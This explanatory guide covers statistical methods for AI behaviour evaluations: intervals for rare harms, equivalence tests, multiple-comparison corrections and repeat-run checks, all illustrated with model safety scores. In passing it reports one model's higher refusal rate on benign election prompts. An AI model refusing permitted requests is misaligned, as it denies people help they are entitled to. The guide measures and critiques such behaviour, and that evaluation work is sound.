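Many behaviour tests have hundreds or thousands of prompts, which may be enough for the usual method. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large tests, and that nobody can say in advance how many prompts are enough for the usual method.

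When a behaviour is rare, the usual 95% interval can need a very large sample to be reliable. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the exact probability that this interval contains the true rate when that rate is 0.5%. The probability rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 results, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all tests. With one failure, the upper end of the interval is about (1 + 1.96) ÷ n, which is just above 0.5% at 591 results and just below it at 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate.

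Even with 1,876 results, the usual interval's coverage is only 89.8%. A test of that size would produce about nine failures, and coverage depends much more on the number of failures than on the number of prompts. Many textbooks allow the usual interval once the expected number of failures reaches 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% with a threshold of 5 and 92.6% with a threshold of 10, however large the test is.

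### Three intervals that work near 0% and 100%

For a test with x passes out of n prompts, let p = x ÷ n and z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. It works out the spread separately for each candidate rate instead of using the observed score, so it never has zero width and never passes 100%:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

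For 299 passes out of 300, this is (1.0031 ± 0.0091) ÷ 1.0128, or 98.1% to 99.9%.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If x passes are observed, the interval's lower end is the true rate at which x or more passes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the true rate at which x or fewer would. Its coverage is never below 95% but is often higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

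The simple Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that all true rates are equally likely before the test. If the behaviour then occurs x times in n trials, the updated probabilities for the true rate follow a beta distribution, Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. If the starting assumption is right, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the interval.

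| Method | 299 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 99.01% to 100.32% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 98.14% to 99.94% | 98.74% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.16% to 99.99% | 98.78% to 100% |
| Simple Bayesian | 98.16% to 99.92% | 98.78% to 99.99% |

The choice among the last three hardly matters. After one failure, they all put the upper limit on the failure rate at nearly 2%, about twice the upper limit of the usual interval.

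Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for tests with up to 40 results, or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different starting assumption. For larger tests, they suggest the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two passes and two failures to the data and then applies the usual formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) also prefers Agresti-Coull, but finds all the alternatives to the usual interval reasonable.

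Wilson intervals can be unreliable for rare harms. Brown and colleagues show that the coverage of a 95% Wilson interval drops to about 84% when the true failure rate is 0.1765 ÷ n, which is 0.06% for 300 prompts. At that rate, about 16% of tests would produce at least one failure, and their intervals would lie entirely above the true rate. This error overstates the harm, so Wilson is still a sensible default for safety scores. Evaluators who need guaranteed coverage should use Clopper-Pearson.

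### A perfect score and the rule of three

If a model's true failure rate is f, the chance that it passes n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution for small f is

f ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. For 300 prompts it gives an upper limit of 1%, and a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The 100% for Claude Mythos 5 is therefore compatible with a failure rate near 1%. The Clopper-Pearson limit is slightly higher, at 1.2%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.

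It takes 3,000 results without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. The results have to be independent, so ten runs of the same 300 prompts do not count as 3,000. A test with no failures can only give an upper limit on the failure rate. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is zero when no harmful output appears, even if the model sometimes produces one.

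### From no failures to one

Failures on the harmful election prompts rose from 0 for Mythos 5 to 1 for Mythos 5.1. If both models were given the same prompts, only one result changed, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 1 because a single change in either direction would be equally extreme.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a measured change is. For paired pass-or-fail results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price method, which adds one imaginary prompt that got worse and one that got better. If one of 300 prompts got worse and none got better, the adjusted shares are 2 ÷ 302 = 0.66% worse and 1 ÷ 302 = 0.33% better, so the estimated failure rate rises by 0.33 points. The standard error is √((0.0066 + 0.0033 − 0.0033²) ÷ 302) = 0.57 points, and the interval runs from −0.8 to +1.5 points, so the new model's failure rate could be lower or higher than the old one's.

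Bowyer and colleagues prefer to calculate the probability that one model is worse than the other. With their unpaired method, the probability that Mythos 5.1 fails more often is 1 − (300 × 301) ÷ (601 × 602) = 75%. Identical scores would give 50%, so one failure raises the probability by 25 percentage points. They also offer a paired method, but Arawjo finds that it deteriorates beyond about 125 prompts and that Bonett-Price controls false positives better.

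Two models with the same low failure rate will often get different scores by chance. Suppose both fail at random on an average of one prompt in 300, and each is tested on 300 prompts. Each has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and their numbers of failures will differ about 69% of the time.

Describing the change as a ratio makes it sound far more certain, because one failure is "infinitely more" than none. The data are compatible with almost any ratio. Given one failure in total, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the new model's share of failures runs from 2.5% to 100%, so its failure rate could be anything from 1/39 of the old model's (0.025 ÷ 0.975) upwards, without limit. Similarly, Claude Fable 5 refused benign election prompts on claude.ai "twice as often" as Claude Opus 5 (0.67% against 0.33%), but this was a difference of two refusals against one.

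### Absolute and relative change

An absolute change is the difference between two rates in percentage points, and a relative change is their ratio. For rare harms, they can give opposite impressions. If the rate of a harmful response rises from 0.001% to 0.002%, it doubles, but the absolute change is only 0.001 percentage points. In a product with ten million conversations a day, daily harmful responses would rise from 100 to 200.

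An evaluator should give both rates in a form people can picture, such as "from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000", and add the volume of use if it is known. Readers who see only "doubled" can't tell how rare the harm is, while those who see only "up 0.001 percentage points" may not realise that this means about 100 extra cases in 10 million uses.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the point about scale with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm. That is one harmful output a day on average. (They treat at least one a day as practically certain, but the chance on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.)

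This kind of multiplication works only if the test resembles real use. One failure on 300 deliberately harmful prompts doesn't mean one election conversation in 300 goes wrong, because most people who ask about elections want nothing harmful.

A change that matters at this scale can also be far too small for an ordinary test to detect. Detecting a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% with 80% power takes about 7.85 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.00001² = 2.4 million independent prompts per model. If a test of 300 prompts shows no change in a rare harm, that is very weak evidence that the harm hasn't doubled. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that overestimates are a problem too, because they cause false alarms and misdirect auditing effort.

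### Ceiling effects and tests with more room

Scores near 100% have little room to rise (a ceiling effect), and scores near 0%, such as rates of refusing benign requests, have little room to fall (a floor effect). After a perfect score, the next model can only tie or do worse. If both models fail a random one in 300 prompts on average, the successor to a model with a perfect score has a 63% chance of looking worse on a 300-prompt test. Developers who compare each release with a perfect predecessor will therefore often report small declines when the true failure rate hasn't changed.

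Anthropic's multi-turn election test uses harder prompts, which leaves more room for scores to differ. Mythos 5.1 scored 90% (± 5%) and Mythos 5 scored 93% (± 5%). But a margin of 5 points at 90% corresponds to only about 140 independent conversations (1.96² × 0.09 ÷ 0.05² = 138). Combining the two margins gives a difference of −3 ± 7.1 points, so it is not yet clear whether the models differ on this test.

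Hard prompts also measure behaviour under pressure, which may change differently from behaviour in ordinary use. Keeping only prompts that the old model failed can also create a false improvement. Suppose the old model typically fails each of these prompts half the time. Its recorded score on them is 0%, while an identical new model would score about 50%. Evaluators can avoid this by running the old model again on the chosen prompts, or by choosing them with a third model.

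Sampling more responses per prompt can reveal behaviour that a single response misses. Angell and colleagues sent five open models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training). When they took only the most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per query, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen with few samples, but the order reversed after about 1,000.

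These percentages measure the share of queries with at least one harmful answer, which can only grow as responses are added, so they are not failure rates. They are also very sensitive to grader error. With 10,000 responses per query, a grader that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to about 63% of queries, even if the model were perfectly safe. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a query's failure rate by orders of magnitude, so thousands of responses to one wording are weak evidence about another. An evaluator interested in a general rate should usually test more prompts rather than collect more responses to each one.

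Where repeated sampling is the right approach, there are ways to reduce the computation it takes. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives unsafe answers more often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered version produces a given harmful response 1,000 times as often as the original, that response counts as one thousandth of a response. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and its estimates can be too low if the altered version rarely produces the kinds of harm that the original does. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model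 and periodically shift sampling towards half-written responses that seem likely to lead to the rare outcome.

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a slightly careless answer and a dangerous one alike. Angell and colleagues used a grader that scores harm on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. Comparing the full grades can reveal a shift that never crosses the cut-off, and it usually takes fewer prompts because more responses contribute to the result. But an average can hide severe harm, since four responses graded 0.25 add as much to it as one graded 1. Graders may also disagree more about degrees of harm than about clear failures. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of responses at each grade and choose any cut-off before they see the results.

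## When a difference may be called an increase or a decrease

In the 500-prompt example, the new model behaved appropriately 2 points less often than the old one, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.1 to +0.1 points. To turn a result like this into words, an evaluator first needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. (This has nothing to do with the margin of error around a score.) With a margin of 3 points, there are four possible verdicts:

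| Verdict | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| Up | Entirely above zero |
| Down | Entirely below zero |
| Too small to matter | Entirely between −3 and +3 points |
| Undetermined | Includes zero and extends beyond −3 or +3 points |

A difference can be statistically significant and still lie inside the equivalence margin, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10. In such cases an evaluator should report both the direction and the size of the difference, as in "down, by less than a point".

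### What a non-significant result supports

A difference is non-significant when its 95% interval includes zero. The interval may still extend far from zero on either side, so non-significance alone supports only the verdict "undetermined". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, notes that a small enough evaluation can't detect anything. If non-significance counted as proof of safety, a developer could clear any model by testing it on very few prompts.

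Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. The statistical guideline for drug trials published by the FDA, the US medicines regulator, calls it "inappropriate" to conclude from such a result that two drugs are equivalent.

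### Testing whether two models are on par

An equivalence test shifts the burden of proof, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it. The test assumes that the models differ by at least the margin, and the evaluator has to show that they don't. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One checks whether the data rule out a fall as large as the margin, and the other does the same for a rise. If both p-values are below 0.05, the evaluator can call the models equivalent within that margin.

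We can calculate both for the 500-prompt example, where the standard error of the difference was 1.09 points:

- Against a 3-point fall: (−2 + 3) ÷ 1.09 = 0.92 standard errors, p = 0.18
- Against a 3-point rise: (3 + 2) ÷ 1.09 = 4.6 standard errors, p < 0.001

The verdict is "undetermined". The data rule out a 3-point rise but not a 3-point fall, so they don't establish equivalence. They also don't establish a decrease, because every version of McNemar's test gave a p-value between 0.07 and 0.10.

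A non-inferiority test uses only the first of these two tests, so it also gives p = 0.18 here. It suits behaviours where only a decline would be a problem. If a shift either way matters, as with political leaning, the evaluator needs both tests.

A confidence interval gives the same answer, but authorities disagree about how wide it should be. Lakens uses a 90% interval, which corresponds to two tests at the 5% level. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a 95% interval, which lowers the risk of falsely claiming equivalence to 2.5%. In the 500-prompt example, the 90% interval runs from −3.8 to −0.2, so both it and the wider 95% interval extend beyond −3.

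The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval can decide a close case. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares listeners' ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference, +0.002 to +0.229, lies inside the margin of 0.25, so the paper treats the two as equivalent. The matching 95% interval has a half-width of 0.1135 × 1.96 ÷ 1.645 = 0.135 and runs from −0.020 to +0.251, just outside the margin. The 95% interval is better for safety claims because it is stricter and the same interval can then be used for all four verdicts.

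Establishing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. Adapting Lakens's formula to paired results, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of success when the models are truly identical needs

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × V ÷ margin² = 8.56 × V ÷ margin²

If 6% of prompts change outcome, V is 0.06, and a 3-point margin requires 8.56 × 0.06 ÷ 0.03² = 571 prompts. A 1-point margin requires about 5,100. The FDA guideline warns that such calculations underestimate the sample size if the true difference isn't zero. For example, if the new model is really 1 point worse, it is only 2 points from the 3-point margin, and the test requires about (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.06 ÷ 0.02² = 930 prompts.

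Even nearly identical scores can fail an equivalence test. In Anthropic's test of malicious use of Claude Code, Mythos 5.1 refused in two fewer of the 610 runs than Mythos 5. If all the runs are independent, the unpaired standard error is 1.68 points and the 90% interval for the difference is −3.1 to +2.4 points. If the ten runs of each prompt always agree, the interval is −9.1 to +8.4 points. Neither interval fits within a 3-point margin, although one from a paired analysis might.

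### Who sets the margin, and when

The FDA guideline requires researchers to state the margin in the trial's protocol and to justify it on clinical grounds as the largest acceptable difference. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing it after the results are in, because nobody could then show that the data hadn't influenced the choice. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of building a language model. Five of its ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and all ten were with a margin of 0.03, so anyone who chose between those margins after seeing the results could decide how many pairs to call equivalent.

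An evaluator who has not set a margin can still report which differences the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the results "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from claims of equivalence. In the 500-prompt example, the 90% interval rules out a fall of more than 3.8 points.

Some AI papers base their margins on the measurements themselves. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because that is small compared with the 30-to-48-point gap between two of its groups of models, and also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* chose 3 points on a 100-point scale partly because human graders typically disagree by more than that. These are reasonable grounds for ranking models or translations, but a safety margin should depend on harm. On a child-safety test,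 a 3-point margin allows three more failed conversations in every hundred, and disagreement among graders doesn't make those failures acceptable.

A margin also has to suit the score. On Anthropic's harmful election prompts, failures rose from 0 to 1 in 300, and the 90% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from about −0.6 to +1.3 points. This shows equivalence within 3 points, but a margin that wide would let the failure rate go from almost nothing to 3%. With a 1-point margin, the result is undetermined. The margin should also be smaller than the smallest effect the evaluator cares about. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that its 5-point margin equals the smallest effect it counts as evidence for a rival explanation, so equivalence doesn't exclude an effect of that size.

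When nobody can say how large a difference matters, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researchers have the resources to detect. The European Medicines Agency says that setting "an arbitrary achievable margin" is not good practice, and that researchers should instead admit that they can't show equivalence to the expected standard. The agency's position is better for safety tests, because under Lakens's rule a developer with a small test would get a wide margin and could call a larger decline "on par".

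The agency recommends consulting experts and patient representatives about the margin. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to one of the margins in a draft FDA guideline because the choice would be subjective and often poorly understood. The choice is subjective in AI evaluation too, and the developer benefits from a wide margin. Specialists in the relevant harm, such as child-protection workers, should therefore have a say in the margin before testing starts.

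Margins can add up across releases. If each of five new models is 3 points worse than the one before, the last is 15 points worse than the original, even though every comparison may have passed. Evaluators can prevent this by also comparing each release with a fixed older model.

### Flawed tests make models look alike

A badly run test usually makes it harder to show a difference but can make it easier to show equivalence. The FDA guideline gives this as a reason for special care. Suppose a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. Any true difference then shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 of its size, so a 4-point fall looks like 3.2 points on average. A test that is too easy also shrinks differences, because both models score close to 100%.

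Drug researchers deal with this by adding a placebo group. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial wasn't sensitive enough to compare two drugs. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes a similar check, using a design outside the group being tested for equivalence. The test clearly separated this design from the best of the group, with a 90% interval of −0.041 to −0.025 for the difference in loss. In a behaviour test, the third model could be an older one known to behave worse. If the test doesn't show a difference between that model and the new one, a finding that the new model is on par with its predecessor means little.

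### When several measures move the same way

Suppose a developer reports nine behaviour measures, all slightly lower than before but none significantly so. The sign test measures how surprising that is. If each measure were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, there would be 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns.

| Measures moving the same way | Calculation | Two-sided p-value |
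|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 2 × 1 ÷ 512 | 0.004 |
| 8 of 9 | 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 512 | 0.04 |
| 7 of 9 | 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) ÷ 512 | 0.18 |

Seven out of nine measures are quite likely to move in the same direction by chance. All nine moving in the same direction looks like convincing evidence of a real change, provided the measures are independent.

Behaviour measures are often correlated, which violates the sign test's assumption of independence. If several of them score the same responses, an unlucky batch lowers them all. Suppose the random error in each of nine deltas has two parts of equal typical size, one specific to that measure and one shared by all nine. If nothing has really changed, all nine deltas are positive only when the shared error, with its sign reversed, is smaller than every specific error. It must then be the smallest of ten similar random numbers, which has a chance of 1 in 10.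 All nine deltas are negative equally often. They therefore all have the same sign 20% of the time, about fifty times as often as they would if the measures were independent.

If all nine measures use the same grader, and it gives lower scores to the new model's writing style, all nine may fall although behaviour hasn't changed. Adding a tenth measure with the same grader doesn't help, so the evaluator has to regrade a sample with a different model or with people.

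The sign test also ignores size, so a fall of 0.1 points counts as much as a fall of 10. A pooled estimate takes size into account. Suppose the nine deltas average −1.0 points and each has a standard error of 1.1. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 1.1 ÷ √9 = 0.37, and the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to −0.3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the shared-error example, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. The standard error becomes 0.37 × √5 = 0.82, and the interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6.

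When all nine measures come from the same prompts, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate this correlation. Averaging the nine results for each prompt, then putting one difference per prompt into the paired formula, already accounts for it.

A hierarchical model estimates the average change and each measure's own change together. It assumes that the true changes vary around a common average, and it moves each observed delta towards that average, with noisier deltas moving further. In the example, if the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and errors are independent, each measure keeps 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1.1²) = 17% of its distance from the average. A measure that fell 3 points, 2 more than the average, is then estimated to have fallen 1 + 0.17 × 2 = 1.3 points.

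Shrinking nine noisy results towards one another protects against reading too much into the worst one, but it can hide a real problem. If eight measures concern tone and the ninth concerns self-harm, there is little reason to expect similar changes, and the statistical model could make a serious decline on self-harm look smaller by pulling it towards eight irrelevant numbers. Evaluators should decide which measures belong together before they see the results.

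### Correcting for many comparisons

A model release involves many comparisons, and each can produce a false positive. With nine independent measures tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%. The simplest way to keep it at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

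Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant results. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 9, the second with 0.05 ÷ 8 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The method also works when the measures are correlated.

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the more lenient goal of limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of significant results that are false. To apply their method to nine tests with a 5% limit, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05 ÷ 9, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value that doesn't exceed its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The method guarantees the limit when the tests are independent or have some kinds of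 positive correlation.

Here are the results for nine invented p-values: 0.002, 0.006, 0.015, 0.021, 0.045, 0.13, 0.34, 0.58 and 0.81.

| Method | Significant results |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 1 |
| Holm | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4 |

The Holm correction suits the few claims a developer puts in a summary, where one false claim would mislead many readers, while the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a long list of measures for staff to investigate.

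The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unpublished ones. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.9%, 0.8 points more than GPT-4o. Taken alone, that gap is 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.03. Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs raises the p-value to 0.065.

Planning can reduce the need for correction. The European Medicines Agency's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) allows researchers to rank their hypotheses in advance and test them in order at the full 5% level, as long as they claim nothing after the first non-significant result. A developer could test for a change on self-harm first, then child safety, then tone.

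A claim that requires every test to succeed also needs no correction. To say that a new model is no worse on any of nine measures, a developer needs nine successful non-inferiority tests, so it cannot pick the best result. But if the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all nine succeed is only 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

### Should safety regressions face the same correction?

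Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real regressions harder to detect. Suppose a developer tracks 40 measures, and the true value of one has fallen by 2.8 standard errors. An uncorrected test would detect this fall 80% of the time. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125, which requires an observed difference of 3.23 standard errors and reduces the chance of detection to 33%. A developer could therefore make regressions harder to detect by adding more measures.

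For this reason EMEA calls correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when researchers use the tests to flag possible risks. It adds that a substantial difference in a serious side effect raises concern whatever its p-value. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, repeats the advice and explains that regulators want evidence that harm is absent, and that failing to prove harm isn't such evidence.

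The argument for correcting declines for multiple comparisons is that false alarms do harm too. With 40 measures and no real change, uncorrected two-sided tests at the 5% level produce an average of 40 × 0.025 = 1 false decline per release. If the developer corrects only the improvements, the expected number of false improvements is 0.025. Readers would see declines release after release and almost no improvements, even though the models' behaviour hadn't changed.

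The FDA guideline says that correcting for multiple comparisons is appropriate when researchers test for side effects, but that missing a real side effect is usually the greater concern. It also says that researchers should consider the number of comparisons when they judge whether an apparent side effect is real.

Testing in two stages can address both concerns. The developer first flags every measure with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, then retests the flagged measures on new prompts. The retest reduces the average number of false declines per release from 1 to 1 × 0.025 = 0.025. If it uses twice as many prompts, the real regression in the example is detected at both stages 0.80 × 0.98 = 78% of the time, compared with 33% under Bonferroni. Until the retest is finished, the developer should describe the result as a possible regression. Safety measures that support a public claim, such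 as "safer than its predecessor", need the same correction as any other claimed improvement, and EMEA treats them that way.

### Significant results can have the wrong sign or size

A significant result from a small test can have the wrong sign or the wrong magnitude. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these Type S and Type M errors. Reporting a rise when the true change is a fall is a Type S error. For Type M errors, the exaggeration ratio measures how many times too large significant estimates are on average.

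Suppose the true fall in the 500-prompt example is 0.55 points, half a standard error. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 × 1.09 = 2.1 points to be significant, so every significant result overstates the size of the change by a factor of at least 1.96 ÷ 0.5 = 3.9. The average size of a significant result is 2.6 points, nearly five times the true change. A significant fall occurs in 7.2% of tests and a significant rise in 0.7%, so about 9% of significant results (0.7 ÷ 7.9) have the wrong sign.

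The same calculation for larger true effects shows how quickly both problems fade:

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | under 0.01% | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | almost none | 1.1 times |

So in a test with reasonable power the direction is fairly safe, but exaggeration remains a problem well after wrong signs have become rare.

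The calculation needs a realistic guess at the true effect from outside the test, because a significant estimate from the test is probably too large. Gelman and Carlin apply it to a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Since voting intentions vary little during a campaign, they consider 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If that guess is right, the study's power is 6%, and a significant result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and exaggerate the difference 9.7-fold on average. For a new AI model, an evaluator could base the guess on changes between earlier releases, as long as those include the ones that weren't significant.

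*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and colleagues (2025), disputes the usefulness of these calculations and recommends testing whether a change exceeds a minimum size that matters. In the 500-prompt example, that would mean showing that the fall is larger than 3 points, not just zero. Instead of an exaggeration ratio, it suggests reporting the smallest difference that could have been significant, here 2.1 points, or correcting the estimate for selection. Gelman's reply, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, published with the paper, still recommends the calculations for people who select results by significance, but explains that Gelman's own work rarely involves such selection.

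Lakens's minimum-effect test is the better basis for claiming that behaviour has changed enough to matter. Gelman and Carlin's calculation still helps someone reading a list of significant changes from small tests, because it shows how much to discount them. A developer can avoid the need for this discount by publishing every measured difference, significant or not.

### One-sided tests and near misses

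If a two-sided test gives a significant result, an evaluator can say whether the behaviour increased or decreased. Formally, the test's null hypothesis is that the difference is exactly zero, which is hardly ever true of two different models. But Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) describes it as two directional tests in practice, one for an increase and one for a decrease. At the usual 5% level, each has a 2.5% error rate.

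A one-sided test for a decline applies the whole 5% false-positive rate to declines, which makes a real decline easier to detect. If the true fall in the 500-prompt example is 2 points, the chance of detecting it rises from 45% to 57%. But the evaluator then can't claim an improvement, however large the observed increase.

Evaluators must choose the direction of a one-sided test before they see the results. In the 500-prompt example, the exact McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.099 and a one-sided p-value of 0.049, so an evaluator who switched to a one-sided test afterwards could announce a significant decline. Anyone who always runs a one-sided test at 5% in the direction of the observed difference has a false-positive rate of 10%. Under the FDA guideline, researchers should justify one-sided tests in advance and preferably use a 2.5% threshold, which removes the advantage of switching.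 For safety screening, a one-sided test at 5% is defensible if the developer uses it for every release and follows up what it finds.

Writers sometimes describe a p-value such as 0.07 as "trending towards significance". This suggests that more data would make the result significant, which may not be true. Suppose the evaluator adds another 500 prompts to the example. The first result was a fall of 1.83 standard errors under the normal approximation, so the combined result reaches 1.96 only if the new prompts show a fall of at least 1.96 × √2 − 1.83 = 0.94 standard errors. The chance of that is 81% if the true fall is 2 points and 17% if nothing has changed, and we can't tell from the first result which is the case.

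Adding prompts when a result narrowly misses significance also causes more false positives. If the evaluator tests at 500 prompts and, whenever the result isn't significant, tests again at 1,000, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%. The FDA guideline requires researchers to plan such interim tests and adjust the significance thresholds. It also notes that trials generally need less evidence to stop early for harm than for benefit.

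### Reporting estimates without a threshold

Some statisticians would drop the significance threshold. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, calls significance "a bad way of trying to summarize data". An interval from −4.1 to +0.1 points and one from −4.3 to −0.1 contain almost the same information, yet only the second counts as a significant decline. The FDA guideline keeps significance tests but recommends reporting exact p-values. For side effects, it favours confidence intervals because they show how imprecise the estimates are when events are rare.

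Lakens defends thresholds by arguing that someone who follows a fixed rule will, in the long run, make false claims no more often than the error rate they chose. Without a rule, a developer can describe a 2-point fall as noise and a 2-point rise as progress, even if both have equally wide intervals. If the write-up leaves out the threshold, someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and may use a standard that nobody wrote down.

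These positions conflict less in practice than in principle, because evaluators can publish the estimate and interval for every measure and reserve the words "increase", "decrease" and "on par" for results that meet a rule they set beforehand. In the 500-prompt example, they would report the 2-point difference with its interval and use none of those words.

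## Repeat-run experiments: how far scores move when the model has not changed

The formulas so far rest on assumptions, such as independent prompts and a grader that treats both models alike. An evaluator can check some of these with an A/A test, which compares a model with itself. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference must come from chance or from a fault in the test.

### What an A/A test adds to a formula

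A/A tests come from the web industry, where companies show two versions of a page to different users and compare the results (an A/B test). In an A/A test, both groups see the same version. If the standard errors are right, about 5% of A/A tests should give a difference that is significant at the 5% level. *Beyond Normality* (2025) cites A/A tests by Kohavi and Longbotham in which the rate reached 30%, a problem no one could have detected from the standard error formula alone.

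*Evaluating Variance Estimates with Relative Efficiency* (Karhadkar, Klys and colleagues, 2025) estimates that measuring the false-positive rate of a test at the 10% level to within one percentage point, with 90% confidence, takes about 2,500 A/A tests (1.645² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01² = 2,435). The paper gets more information from each A/A test by dividing the observed difference by its standard error and squaring the result. If the standard errors are correct, these squares should average 1, and checking the average takes roughly half to two-thirds as many tests. Even ten independent A/A tests can expose a serious fault this way, because an average above 2 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

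*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the idea to behaviour and called it a "null test". Two small open models answered 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. Two samples of responses from the same model showed no difference, as they should. Most of the noise came from the models' responses and little from the grader, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better grader.

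### Variation from questions and variation from responses

Wang has made the largest set of measurements of this kind, using millions of results on individual questions. The starting point is the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Wang calls the first part data noise and the second part, which comes from randomness in responses, prediction noise.

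For example, suppose a model always passes half of the prompts and passes each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 80%. Each half is 20 points from that average, so the variance between prompts is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within a prompt is 0 for the first half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, which averages 0.12. The total is 0.16, which equals 0.8 × 0.2, the variance of a single pass/fail result with an 80% pass rate.

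When a model is compared with itself on the same questions, differences in question difficulty add no variance, because each question is equally hard for both runs. The variance of the per-question difference is then twice the response variance. With the example's response variance of 0.12 and 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two runs is √(2 × 0.12 ÷ 500) = 2.2 points.

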